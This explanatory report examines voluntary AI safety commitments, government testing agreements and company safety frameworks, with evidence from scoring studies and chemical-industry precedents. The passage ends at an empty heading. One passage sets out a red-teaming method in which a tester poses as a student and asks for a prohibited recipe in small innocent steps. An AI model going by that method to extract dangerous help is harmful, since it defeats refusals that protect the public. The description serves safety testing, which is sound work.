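# Voluntary AI safety commitments, government testing agreements and transparency schemes: what they cover and how well they have worked

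## What a voluntary AI safety regime is and how to judge one

A voluntary AI safety regime is a set of arrangements in which companies that build advanced AI systems agree to test them, protect them and report on them although no law obliges them to. Since 2023 governments have relied mainly on such arrangements to oversee frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The usual starting point is a voluntary commitment: a public promise by a company to a government that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it. (A regulator may still pursue a company that deceives its customers, but it does so under some other law.)

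The frontier is hard to define because it moves. The promises that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as Ee and O'Brien reported at the time in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Read literally, that phrase covered no model that the public could use yet.

In 2023 the United States had no statute on frontier AI, and the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. Voluntary commitments were quicker to arrange. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of leading AI companies in May, and on July 21 the White House announced commitments from seven firms. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).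 The paper also describes advantages that voluntary commitments would have even if a legislature were ready to act. Companies can try different ways of meeting a goal, they can aim at something other than minimising their legal risk, and one set of commitments can apply across countries with different legal systems.

Any account of why the companies agreed is partly guesswork. A promise that each firm interprets for itself is probably less of a burden than a rule. Ee and O'Brien saw a more specific attraction in White House backing for information-sharing, which might ease the worry that antitrust law stops rivals from cooperating on safety. They left open whether the commitments would turn out to be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation", and a company might well have signed hoping they would block it. Older industries offer a partial precedent. Nash found that US trade associations'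 environmental codes emerged in industries that citizens and governments distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

### Four kinds of instrument

Voluntary schemes differ in what companies provide. In a pledge, such as the 2023 White House commitments, companies only make promises. Disclosure schemes go further by having companies report information in a set form. The G7 group of rich democracies has one, in which developers of advanced AI answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risk.

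A testing agreement gives a government body negotiated access to a company's models for evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute examines some models before their release under such agreements. Technical standards are written methods that an organisation can adopt or ignore, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These categories can overlap, since a pledge may include a promise to disclose and a government tester may follow a published standard.

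These instruments tend to include the same few practices. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities or safeguards before its public release. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and filters, that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously to find its weaknesses. For example, a tester might pose as a chemistry student, ask for a prohibited recipe in small, innocent-looking steps, and note where the model stops refusing.

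In the 2023 pledges, companies promised to red-team their models, but Ee and O'Brien noted that the pledges did not explain how the results would affect the decision to release a model. If a company explains this anywhere, it does so in its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks, released with the model.

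### Six questions

A list of signatories reveals little about conduct. The following questions apply to every scheme.

1. What does it cover? A scheme may specify the models, the dangers and the stage of development to which it applies, or it may leave all of this vague. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state both its goal and the evidence that would show completion. Without that, nobody can later decide whether a company kept it.
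2. Who joined? One absent frontier developer can matter more than ten minor signatories. Long lists also bring in firms for which a promise makes little sense, for instance a promise to guard model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from a company that mostly does not develop models.
3. Did they do what they promised? A company can carry out half of a commitment, or announce that it takes part and change nothing.
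4. Who can verify it? Wang and colleagues scored companies on their own public documents alone, so a zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had done the work and kept quiet about it.
5. Would they have done it anyway? This is the question of additionality, the part of a company's conduct that would not have happened without the commitment. A developer that already red-teams its models, and then promises to red-team them, keeps its promise without doing anything new.
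6. What follows a breach? The answer may be a fine, expulsion, bad press or nothing at all.

Additionality is the hardest of these to establish, because it requires comparing what developers did with what they would have done without the regime. Only a handful of companies are frontier developers, and the best-known signed early, so there are few non-signatories to compare them with. Researchers studying voluntary pollution programmes have had better data, because they could use public emissions records to compare thousands of factories, some in a programme and some not.

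### What voluntary programmes achieved in other industries

In 1989 the main trade association of the US chemical industry created a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. Five years earlier, a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the American public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the programme's rules. Members had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. The codes prescribed procedures but set no pollution targets. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association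 could revoke a firm's membership but had never done so for failure to meet the codes.

Many economists would expect such a design to fail. Firms in an industry share a reputation, so each gains when the others clean up, even if it spends nothing itself. A firm can free-ride in this way without even joining the scheme. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) also discusses adverse selection, in which poor performers join to hide among good ones, and moral hazard, in which members claim the credit for joining but shirk the effort. Some scholars argue, however, that shame before peers, shared norms and the exchange of know-how can hold firms to a standard without formal penalties. The chemical association held thousands of meetings a year, which gave these informal influences plenty of opportunity to work.

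King and Lenox tested the two views on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, over the years 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which US manufacturers must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit that year, and scored every facility on the difference:

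relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A positive score therefore marks a facility that is dirtier than its peers. The researchers averaged the scores across each firm's facilities and found that dirtier firms were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. The second result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant when they added fixed effects, which remove the influence of permanent differences between firms. However, few firms entered or left the programme in those years, so this stricter test relied on few changes in membership. The researchers found no evidence in either analysis that membership helped.

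Meanwhile the industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50%. Anyone who looked only at the trend would have credited the programme.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* more directly addresses the problem of who chooses to join. Membership is a decision for the whole company, while pollution differs from plant to plant. Suppose local pressure over a plant in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more inclined to join. Dow's plant in Louisiana then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana, so its emissions are better evidence of what membership does. The researchers applied this idea to 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In the raw figures, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity and measured against plant size, fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, against 2.6% for non-members. That advantage disappeared once the researchers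 adjusted for differences between members and non-members. In several versions of their model, membership even raised pollution intensity by 7 to 9%, an estimate they later revised upward. Attributing a frontier developer's improving safety record to its promises could be misleading in the same way.

Voluntary programmes have also disappointed beyond the chemical industry. According to EPOnline's *Study* (2008), Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides examined more than 30,000 firms and found that those outside voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7% better than participants.

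ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, has a better record. A site that wants certification must review its practices, draw up a plan and assign responsibility for carrying it out. Sites may declare their own compliance, but the standard's sponsor strongly encourages them to bring in outside auditors, and certification requires an audit every year. The first round costs from $25,000 to over $100,000 per site. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash compared 151 certified facilities with more than 3,500 others covered by US clean air law. They estimated that certification cut the share of time a facility spent in breach of that law by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year.

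The plain averages are much closer, at 11.4% of the time for certified facilities and 12.5% for the rest. So most of the estimated benefit depends on how the model adjusts for past compliance and for which facilities chose to certify, and other modellers might adjust differently. Still, *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets*, a separate study of thousands of US manufacturing sites, also found that environmental performance improved after adoption. Its author contrasts this with the poor results of programmes that lacked independent verification.

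It is unclear whether outside audits make voluntary programmes more effective. Potoski and Prakash suspect that they do, and the managers and regulators they interviewed repeatedly said that external audits guarded against deliberate shirking, but their data could not test the idea. Responsible Care later provided something close to a test when it made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. King has been more upbeat. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he cites a federal report that credits his research with helping the programme achieve its promise, but the later data do not support this, at least on emissions. One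 possible reason for the lack of a discernible effect is that auditors can only check what a code requires, and these codes began as lists of procedures.

The wider literature does not settle the matter. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024) pools 103 studies of 23 programmes and calls earlier research inconclusive, partly because most studies looked at a single programme. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification*, a review of eco-labels for goods and services, found only 14 studies with credible methods, 6 of which detected a benefit.

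Penalties may matter more than audits. King and Lenox compared Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, which the scholar Joseph Rees judged highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice passed its own unfavourable findings to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox infer, cautiously and from very few cases, that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can impose sanctions. Fellow members of a trade association make poor enforcers, in part because antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another. Outsiders also need information to act on. King and Lenox could do their own study only because US law had forced chemical plants to publish their emissions, and they thought such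 an investigation would be almost impossible in many industries.

ISO 14001 also operated alongside binding law. Potoski and Prakash found that it improved compliance with clean air rules that government inspectors enforced, and they expressly do not claim that it would work if those rules were weaker. Frontier AI in 2023 shared one advantage with the nuclear industry that the chemical industry lacked: it had few companies, which makes free-riders easier to spot. But regulation had dampened competition among nuclear operators, whereas AI developers were racing one another. No regulator could order AI developers to shut down, and outsiders had no public register for checking the developers' claims about themselves.

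## The 2023 White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. The promises fill about three pages of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), under the headings of safety, security and trust.

Under the heading of safety, the companies promised to have their own staff and independent experts red-team their major new models. They agreed to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; what a model can do once it has access to tools or physical machinery; a model's capacity to copy itself; and bias and discrimination. They also promised to "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for doing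 so.

In their security commitments, companies promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft as carefully as their most valuable trade secrets. This meant restricting access to staff who need it, storing the weights in a secure environment and running a programme to detect insider threats. They also promised to reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses in their AI systems, either through new bounties, contests or prizes or by adding the systems to existing bug-bounty programmes.

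The other four promises fall under the heading of trust. Companies would help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, using watermarks (signals embedded in the content) or provenance data (a record of where the content came from), and would offer a tool for checking whether their system had made a particular item. They would publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests. They would prioritise research on societal risks. Finally, they would build AI to help with "society's greatest challenges", such as cancer detection and climate change, and would help students, workers and citizens understand the technology.

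Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on its new model, but "advancing privacy" and "protecting children" have no clear point of completion. The watermarking promise applies only to systems introduced after the company has developed a watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one. Ee and O'Brien noted that it also leaves out text, so AI-written disinformation could circulate unmarked. They also noted that the companies had not agreed on when to let the public download a model's weights. Meta had done this with some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant.

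### Who signed, and for which models

Eight more companies joined on September 12, 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. xAI is not a signatory.

The original promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier, which included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. Most of the companies that joined in September were not at the frontier, so this scope would have required very little of them. The September version, which Wang and colleagues quote, instead covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

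If Cohere had released a model in late 2023 that was better than all its earlier models but worse than GPT-4, the September wording would have covered it but the July wording would not. Neither wording covers models that companies had already released, or a smaller, cheaper version of a company's best model, even if millions of people would use it.

The September wording is narrower in one unusual case. It refers to the most advanced model a company has "produced", which could include an unreleased one. If so, the wording would not cover a weaker model that the company released, even if that model was more capable than anything else on the market.

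The meaning of "current" is also unclear. If it refers to the day of signing, the July clause covered a growing number of models as the industry passed GPT-4. If it refers to the time of each new model's release, the clause covers only models more powerful than any already released. The list of named models suggests a fixed date, but the companies could reasonably read it either way.

The promises on red-teaming and public reporting are also limited to public releases, so a company would not have to report publicly on a powerful new model that it used only internally. These limits have less effect on the promises about information-sharing and societal research, which do not depend on a particular model.

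### The first anniversary

In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each promise, and asked outside researchers for comment. All the companies but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on information-sharing, rewards for outsiders and public reporting. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, a summary of her article, describes welcome progress "with big caveats" and says it was unclear what the commitments had changed.

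Merve Hickok, who lectures on AI and democracy, was harsher. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Tech companies nowhere near developing safe and trustworthy AI* reports that she saw some good practices in the companies' own products, but told the magazine that they were "nowhere near where we need them to be" on governance and protecting rights. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, another review after one year, called adherence "patchy".

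Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, was more positive, at least about reporting. He told MLex, a regulatory news service, that companies had "lived up to" their promise to publish a model card with each major new system. MLex also asked the original signatories what they had done, and again all but Inflection gave details. Inflection's chief executive, Sean White, instead sent a statement that the company was continuing to work on safety evaluation and red-teaming.

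These checks relied heavily on what companies chose to tell journalists, and they covered few, if any, of the later signatories. They also had no common standard for deciding whether a company had kept a promise.

### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani tried to supply such a standard. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the White House text, and scored all 16 companies on every one. They used only documents the companies had made public by December 31, 2024, excluding press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They first gathered model cards, technical reports, blog posts and policies by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for anything they had missed.

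Two of the researchers independently scored every pair of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The paper calls this rate "substantial agreement", which seems generous. Slightly more than half of the final scores were passes, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Even with the same evidence, two careful readers often disagreed about whether a company had kept its word, and the researchers attribute much of this disagreement to vague promises and uneven company documents.

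OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the others had had more than 15 months. The mean was 53.3%. (Different versions of the abstract give 52%, 53% and 54%, but the published score sheet contains 256 passes out of 480, which is 53.3%.)

The averages vary from promise to promise, which the overall figure doesn't show. The last column of the table below gives the indicator that the fewest companies passed.

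| Promise | Indicators | Average score | Hardest indicator, and companies passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Testing for every listed danger: 2 |
| Information-sharing | 4 | 53% | Sharing non-public information with government: 2 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% (see below) | Insider-threat programme: 1, plus 1 by default |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% | A dedicated bounty, contest or prize: 4 |
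| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% | Marking audio: 14, many by default |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Severe-risk evaluations: 5; adversarial test results: 5 |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Empowering trust and safety teams: 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | Helping citizens to understand AI: 0 |

Buchanan could be satisfied while Heikkilä was not partly because companies mostly kept their promise to report publicly but often left out the information most relevant to safety. All 16 companies described what their products could do, which also serves as marketing. Only five published evaluations of severe dangers, such as help with weapons, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Only Anthropic and OpenAI did both.

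The results for information-sharing are similarly split. All 16 companies passed the indicator for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but the researchers found no evidence that members shared sensitive information there. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the indicator for sharing information with government, because they signed testing agreements with the institute in 2024.

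### Early signers and forum members

The seven companies from July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight from September averaged 44.6%. The gap was even larger between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, which averaged 74.4% (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), and the other ten companies, which averaged 40.7%.

These are almost the same gap, because all six forum members signed in July and Inflection was the only other company that did. Inflection scored 36.7%, below the September average. Signing early does not seem to have raised Inflection's score much, though it is hard to be sure from one company outside the forum.

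Forum membership also earned points directly, because it counted as evidence that a company shared information with other companies and belonged to a body that circulates information on risks. But dropping both indicators for all 16 companies only shrinks the gap from about 34 percentage points to about 30. Most of it must come from something else, such as the members' greater resources or their longer experience of publishing on safety. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. The best performers seem to have signed first, unlike in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, where dirtier firms were more likely to join.

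### How to read the two extreme scores

Watermarking and provenance had by far the highest average score, at 92.2%. But the researchers gave eight of the 16 companies, including Anthropic, the full four points by default because their flagship products did not produce images or audio. These eight companies account for 32 of the 59 points awarded in this category.

The paper gives an average of 83.9%, or 26 of 31 possible points, for the eight companies that did make such content. This figure also excludes Amazon's default pass for audio, since its Nova models made only images and video. Apple lost four of the five missing points because it had announced that it would label AI-generated images in their metadata but had not shown that it was doing so. Stability AI lost the other point, for audio.

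So companies did well here even without the free points, perhaps partly because they had a ready-made standard to adopt. Six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a common format for recording where a file came from. But the test was also fairly easy to pass, since a company only had to mark the output of one of its public models. Microsoft, for example, passed on audio because it watermarked speech from a single feature that imitates a user's voice. A pass also doesn't show that the marks survive editing or that viewers notice them.

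Security of model weights had the lowest average score, given as 17% in the paper's abstract and 22.9% in the body. According to the appendix, the higher figure includes three points that Palantir received by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. Each company could earn up to three points, for a possible total of 48. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI earned two each on evidence, and Amazon and Google earned one each, which makes eight points, or 16.7%. Palantir's three points raise the total to 11, or 22.9%.

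The 17% figure is the better one, because it counts only companies that provided some evidence. Excluding Palantir altogether gives eight points out of 45, or 17.8%, so how its missing score is treated hardly matters. The 17% figure is also the only one that fits the rest of the paper. Wang and colleagues state that 11 companies scored zero and that none received full marks, and neither is true if Palantir scored three out of three. Palantir's overall result is also inconsistent. It is 36.7% in the text and 46.7% in the score sheet, a difference of exactly three points out of 30. The researchers probably changed Palantir's entry late and did not update everything that depended on it.

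The 36 default passes also raise the overall mean. Excluding them from both the points earned and the points available lowers the mean from 53.3% to 49.5%.

### What a zero proves

A zero may reflect only a lack of disclosure, so how much it counts against a company depends on what the company promised. Except for public reporting, the companies never promised to publish proof. They also had a good reason not to describe their weight security in detail, since that could help a thief. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all sell security services to clients, but scored zero because they did not clearly disclose using similar measures to protect their own models, though they may have used them. Still, for each of the three measures, at least one company published documentation, so some disclosure was possible.

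Companies have much less reason to keep bounties secret, because a bounty works only if outsiders know about it. Eight companies scored zero on bounties, and in most cases the most likely explanation is that they had no suitable programme. A lack of public evidence comes closest to proving a breach for the commitment on public reporting, because a safety report that nobody can find has not informed the public, whatever work the company did in private.

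Even then, a company breached a promise only if the promise applied to the model in question. The researchers scored each company's flagship as of the end of 2024 without first establishing that it met either version of the scope clause. For Salesforce, they scored XGen, a model family whose 2023 technical report from the company described a version with 7 billion parameters. That is tiny by frontier standards, and the July wording would clearly have excluded it. The September wording also excluded it if Salesforce already had the model when it signed.

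The scoring is stricter than the promises in at least one other place. Companies agreed either to create a bounty, contest or prize, or to include AI systems in an existing bug-bounty programme. The researchers scored these options as two separate indicators, so Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta got 50% for choosing one. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise, which is a better result than the average score of 34.4% suggests.

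Other choices favoured the companies. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers knew this but decided to credit any constructive step. They also had to take most documents at face value because they could not inspect a company's access controls or observe its red team.

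A few judgments look inconsistent. Google failed the indicator for testing every listed danger because its reports did not cover tool use, and Amazon failed because it had no evidence on tool use or self-replication. Anthropic passed, but the written justification covers only national security, weapons and "trust and safety". Anthropic published tests of autonomous replication elsewhere, so the pass may be fair, but the appendix does not show that it is. Small differences, like the single point between OpenAI and Anthropic, therefore mean very little. The gap between these two companies and most of the September signatories is too large for a few debatable judgments to explain.

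The choice of indicators also affects the total. Public reporting has seven indicators and weight security has three, so a company gains more by writing thorough model cards than by protecting its models from theft. Weighting the eight promises equally lowers the mean to 49%, even with the default passes.

The companies' own accounts are a poor substitute for this kind of scoring. Meta said it had kept the information-sharing promise by publishing material on its models, but the researchers rejected this claim because anyone could already read the material. Salesforce cited a bug-bounty programme aimed at AI-powered attacks, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues preferred Anthropic's web page, which lists each of the company's commitments and the steps it has taken to meet them. Such a page gives critics specific claims to check, though it does not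 prove that the company has done enough.

### Would the companies have done it anyway?

Observers doubted from the start that the promises would change much. Slaughter and May, a law firm, pointed out in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies already red-teamed their models before release and published some information about them. It was unclear whether the promises would make them disclose anything they preferred to withhold. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a news item from the time of the announcement, also suggested that the companies might already be keeping most of the promises.

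The scoring study cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that did not sign. Some of its evidence also predates the promises. Meta earned points for climate research and for education based on documents from 2022, and Salesforce earned its child-protection point based on a source from 2019. These activities may well satisfy the wording of the promises, but the promises cannot have caused them. A better test would score the same companies on what they had published by June 2023 and add some non-signatories for comparison. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the promises from the effects of growing public concern, new laws abroad and the companies' ordinary development.

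The Frontier Model Forum is probably the best candidate for something the commitments caused. The companies had promised to establish or join a forum, and Ee and O'Brien noted that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one five days after the announcement. Five days is too short to organise an industry body from nothing, so the founders must have been planning it already. The White House may have given them a reason to finish and some political cover for cooperating with competitors. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

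Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done about each part of it. They hope the reports would also clarify what companies changed because of the commitment. That seems optimistic, because companies have a strong incentive to present work they had already planned as a result of the commitment. The reports would be more useful for showing whether companies had kept their commitments.

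### After the change of administration

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but the companies' commitments did not depend on that order. Wang and colleagues state in an October 2025 paper that the commitments "were not undone".

The commitments expire once regulations cover "substantially the same issues". The expiry clause does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that a European or state law had ended its promise. It also does not say what happens if a law covers only some of the eight subjects, or who would decide.

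This uncertainty may not matter much in practice, because the Biden White House never created a mechanism to monitor the promises. It said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but that depended on officials who have since left. The Trump administration later obtained its own voluntary agreement, the White House Accord of September 2026.

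## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the companies' safety frameworks

On May 21, 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The summit followed one that the UK had held at Bletchley Park the year before. The White House signatories were nearly all North American, but the Seoul signatories also included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. xAI, which never signed the White House commitments, agreed to the Seoul ones.

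The companies reaffirmed the substance of all eight White House promises. Each also made a new promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would explain in advance which risks from its models the company would consider intolerable, and what the company would do if a model came close to posing them.

### Three outcomes

The text, which is available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes".

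The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. They agreed to assess each frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, explain how they chose them, and describe the safeguards that would keep risks below them. If no safeguards could do this, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

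Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide someone with basic training through making a dangerous pathogen. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company has to add safeguards and test them. If people can still get the instructions out of the model, the company has to shelve it.

The second outcome is accountability, mostly within the company. Signatories agreed to develop internal governance and assign the roles and resources needed to keep the first set of promises. No outside body is responsible for deciding whether they have done so.

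The third outcome is transparency. Companies would publish how they were carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would be dangerous or would reveal "sensitive commercial information" to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Each company judges that benefit for itself, but it should still share more detail with "trusted actors" such as its home government. Companies would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing their models.

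The promise to stop is much stronger than anything in the White House text, but a company that sets its thresholds high enough will never have to stop. Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, wanted international agreement on such "red lines", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Under the Seoul text, companies need only seek input from trusted actors, and from governments "as appropriate". The text also states that it should be possible to assess whether a company's thresholds "have been breached", which gives outsiders a fair test to apply to the frameworks.

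Companies may also change their approach later, provided they explain the changes and the reasons for them in public.

### Who published a framework

On February 7, 2025, days before the Paris summit, the UK government added Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, bringing the number of signatories to 20 (MLex, 2025). An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from around the time of the summit, lists 11 companies with frameworks. Nvidia had become the twelfth by March, when METR (2025) compared the frameworks. The number of companies with frameworks was still 12 in December, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

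| What the company published | Signed in May 2024 | Signed in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft only until August 2025) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) | |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

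Ten of the 16 original signatories therefore did what they had promised, if xAI's draft counts. None of the three Chinese signatories did. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, never signed.

A company that builds no frontier models could argue that it had nothing to publish, because the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That is a reasonable defence for IBM, but a weaker one for Mistral and Zhipu, which present themselves as serious competitors to the American developers. Neither had published a framework by June 2026, two years after signing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). (The index uses Zhipu's newer name, Z.ai.)

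The commitments probably caused some companies to write frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four in September 2024. Three came from signatories, and at least two of those predated the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's is from September 2023, and OpenAI (2025) dates its own to December 2023. The total then tripled in about six months, and every new framework came from a company that had promised one by a deadline in that period. This is better evidence that commitments changed what companies did than any available for the White House promises, but it isn't conclusive, because the EU was then drafting a code of practice under which companies would be asked for similar documents.

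### What the frameworks contain

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, graded all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). SaferAI adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into four equally weighted groups covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on every criterion, giving lower marks for "we may consider" than for "we will".

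The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has seven outside experts review evidence on nine companies and give them letter grades in six areas, including safety frameworks. The experts decide for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, grade for frameworks |
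|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | not graded |
| Magic | 11% | not graded |
| Naver | 10% | not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | not graded |
| Alibaba, Z.ai | no framework | D- |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | no framework | F |

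The low percentages partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational, and no AI company has had the decades that nuclear operators have had to develop risk management. However, they also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied its competitors' best practice on each criterion. That is three times the median of 18%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting practices already in use elsewhere in the industry.

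The scores on the points that the companies had promised in Seoul are more useful than the totals. Thresholds were supposed to be checkable, but eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for putting numbers on the capabilities that would trigger a response. Many used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift they meant. OpenAI was more specific about AI that speeds up AI research. Its threshold is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Outsiders would still need OpenAI's internal data to tell whether it had reached that threshold, but they would know what data to ask for.

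No company scored above 50% on the promise to stop. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI's score looks generous, because the company wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". Under the study's own scoring rule, the word "may" should have lowered its score further.

Outside scrutiny was weak too. All 12 companies scored zero on whether they had promised to let external evaluators write up their findings without interference. G42 did commit to annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic planned roughly annual third-party reviews, but these would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked.

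The rankings warrant some caution. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which then came third. The researchers disclose this, but the criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, one of the graders, so G42 had help from people who knew the criteria. The institute's four headings for frameworks are the same as SaferAI's, so the two rankings are less independent than they look. The institute's panel also gave some credit for things outside the documents, such as the dedicated safety teams at Alibaba and Z.ai.

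Both studies nonetheless rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest. They disagree on Google DeepMind and Meta, but Stelling and colleagues scored those two only one percentage point apart.

Publishing a framework does not guarantee that a company will follow it. Of the five companies with published frameworks reviewed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), two reported putting most of their policies into practice, one was still doing so, and the institute could not tell how far the other two had got. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its draft framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The draft also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI published the final version in August without the thresholds.

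### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

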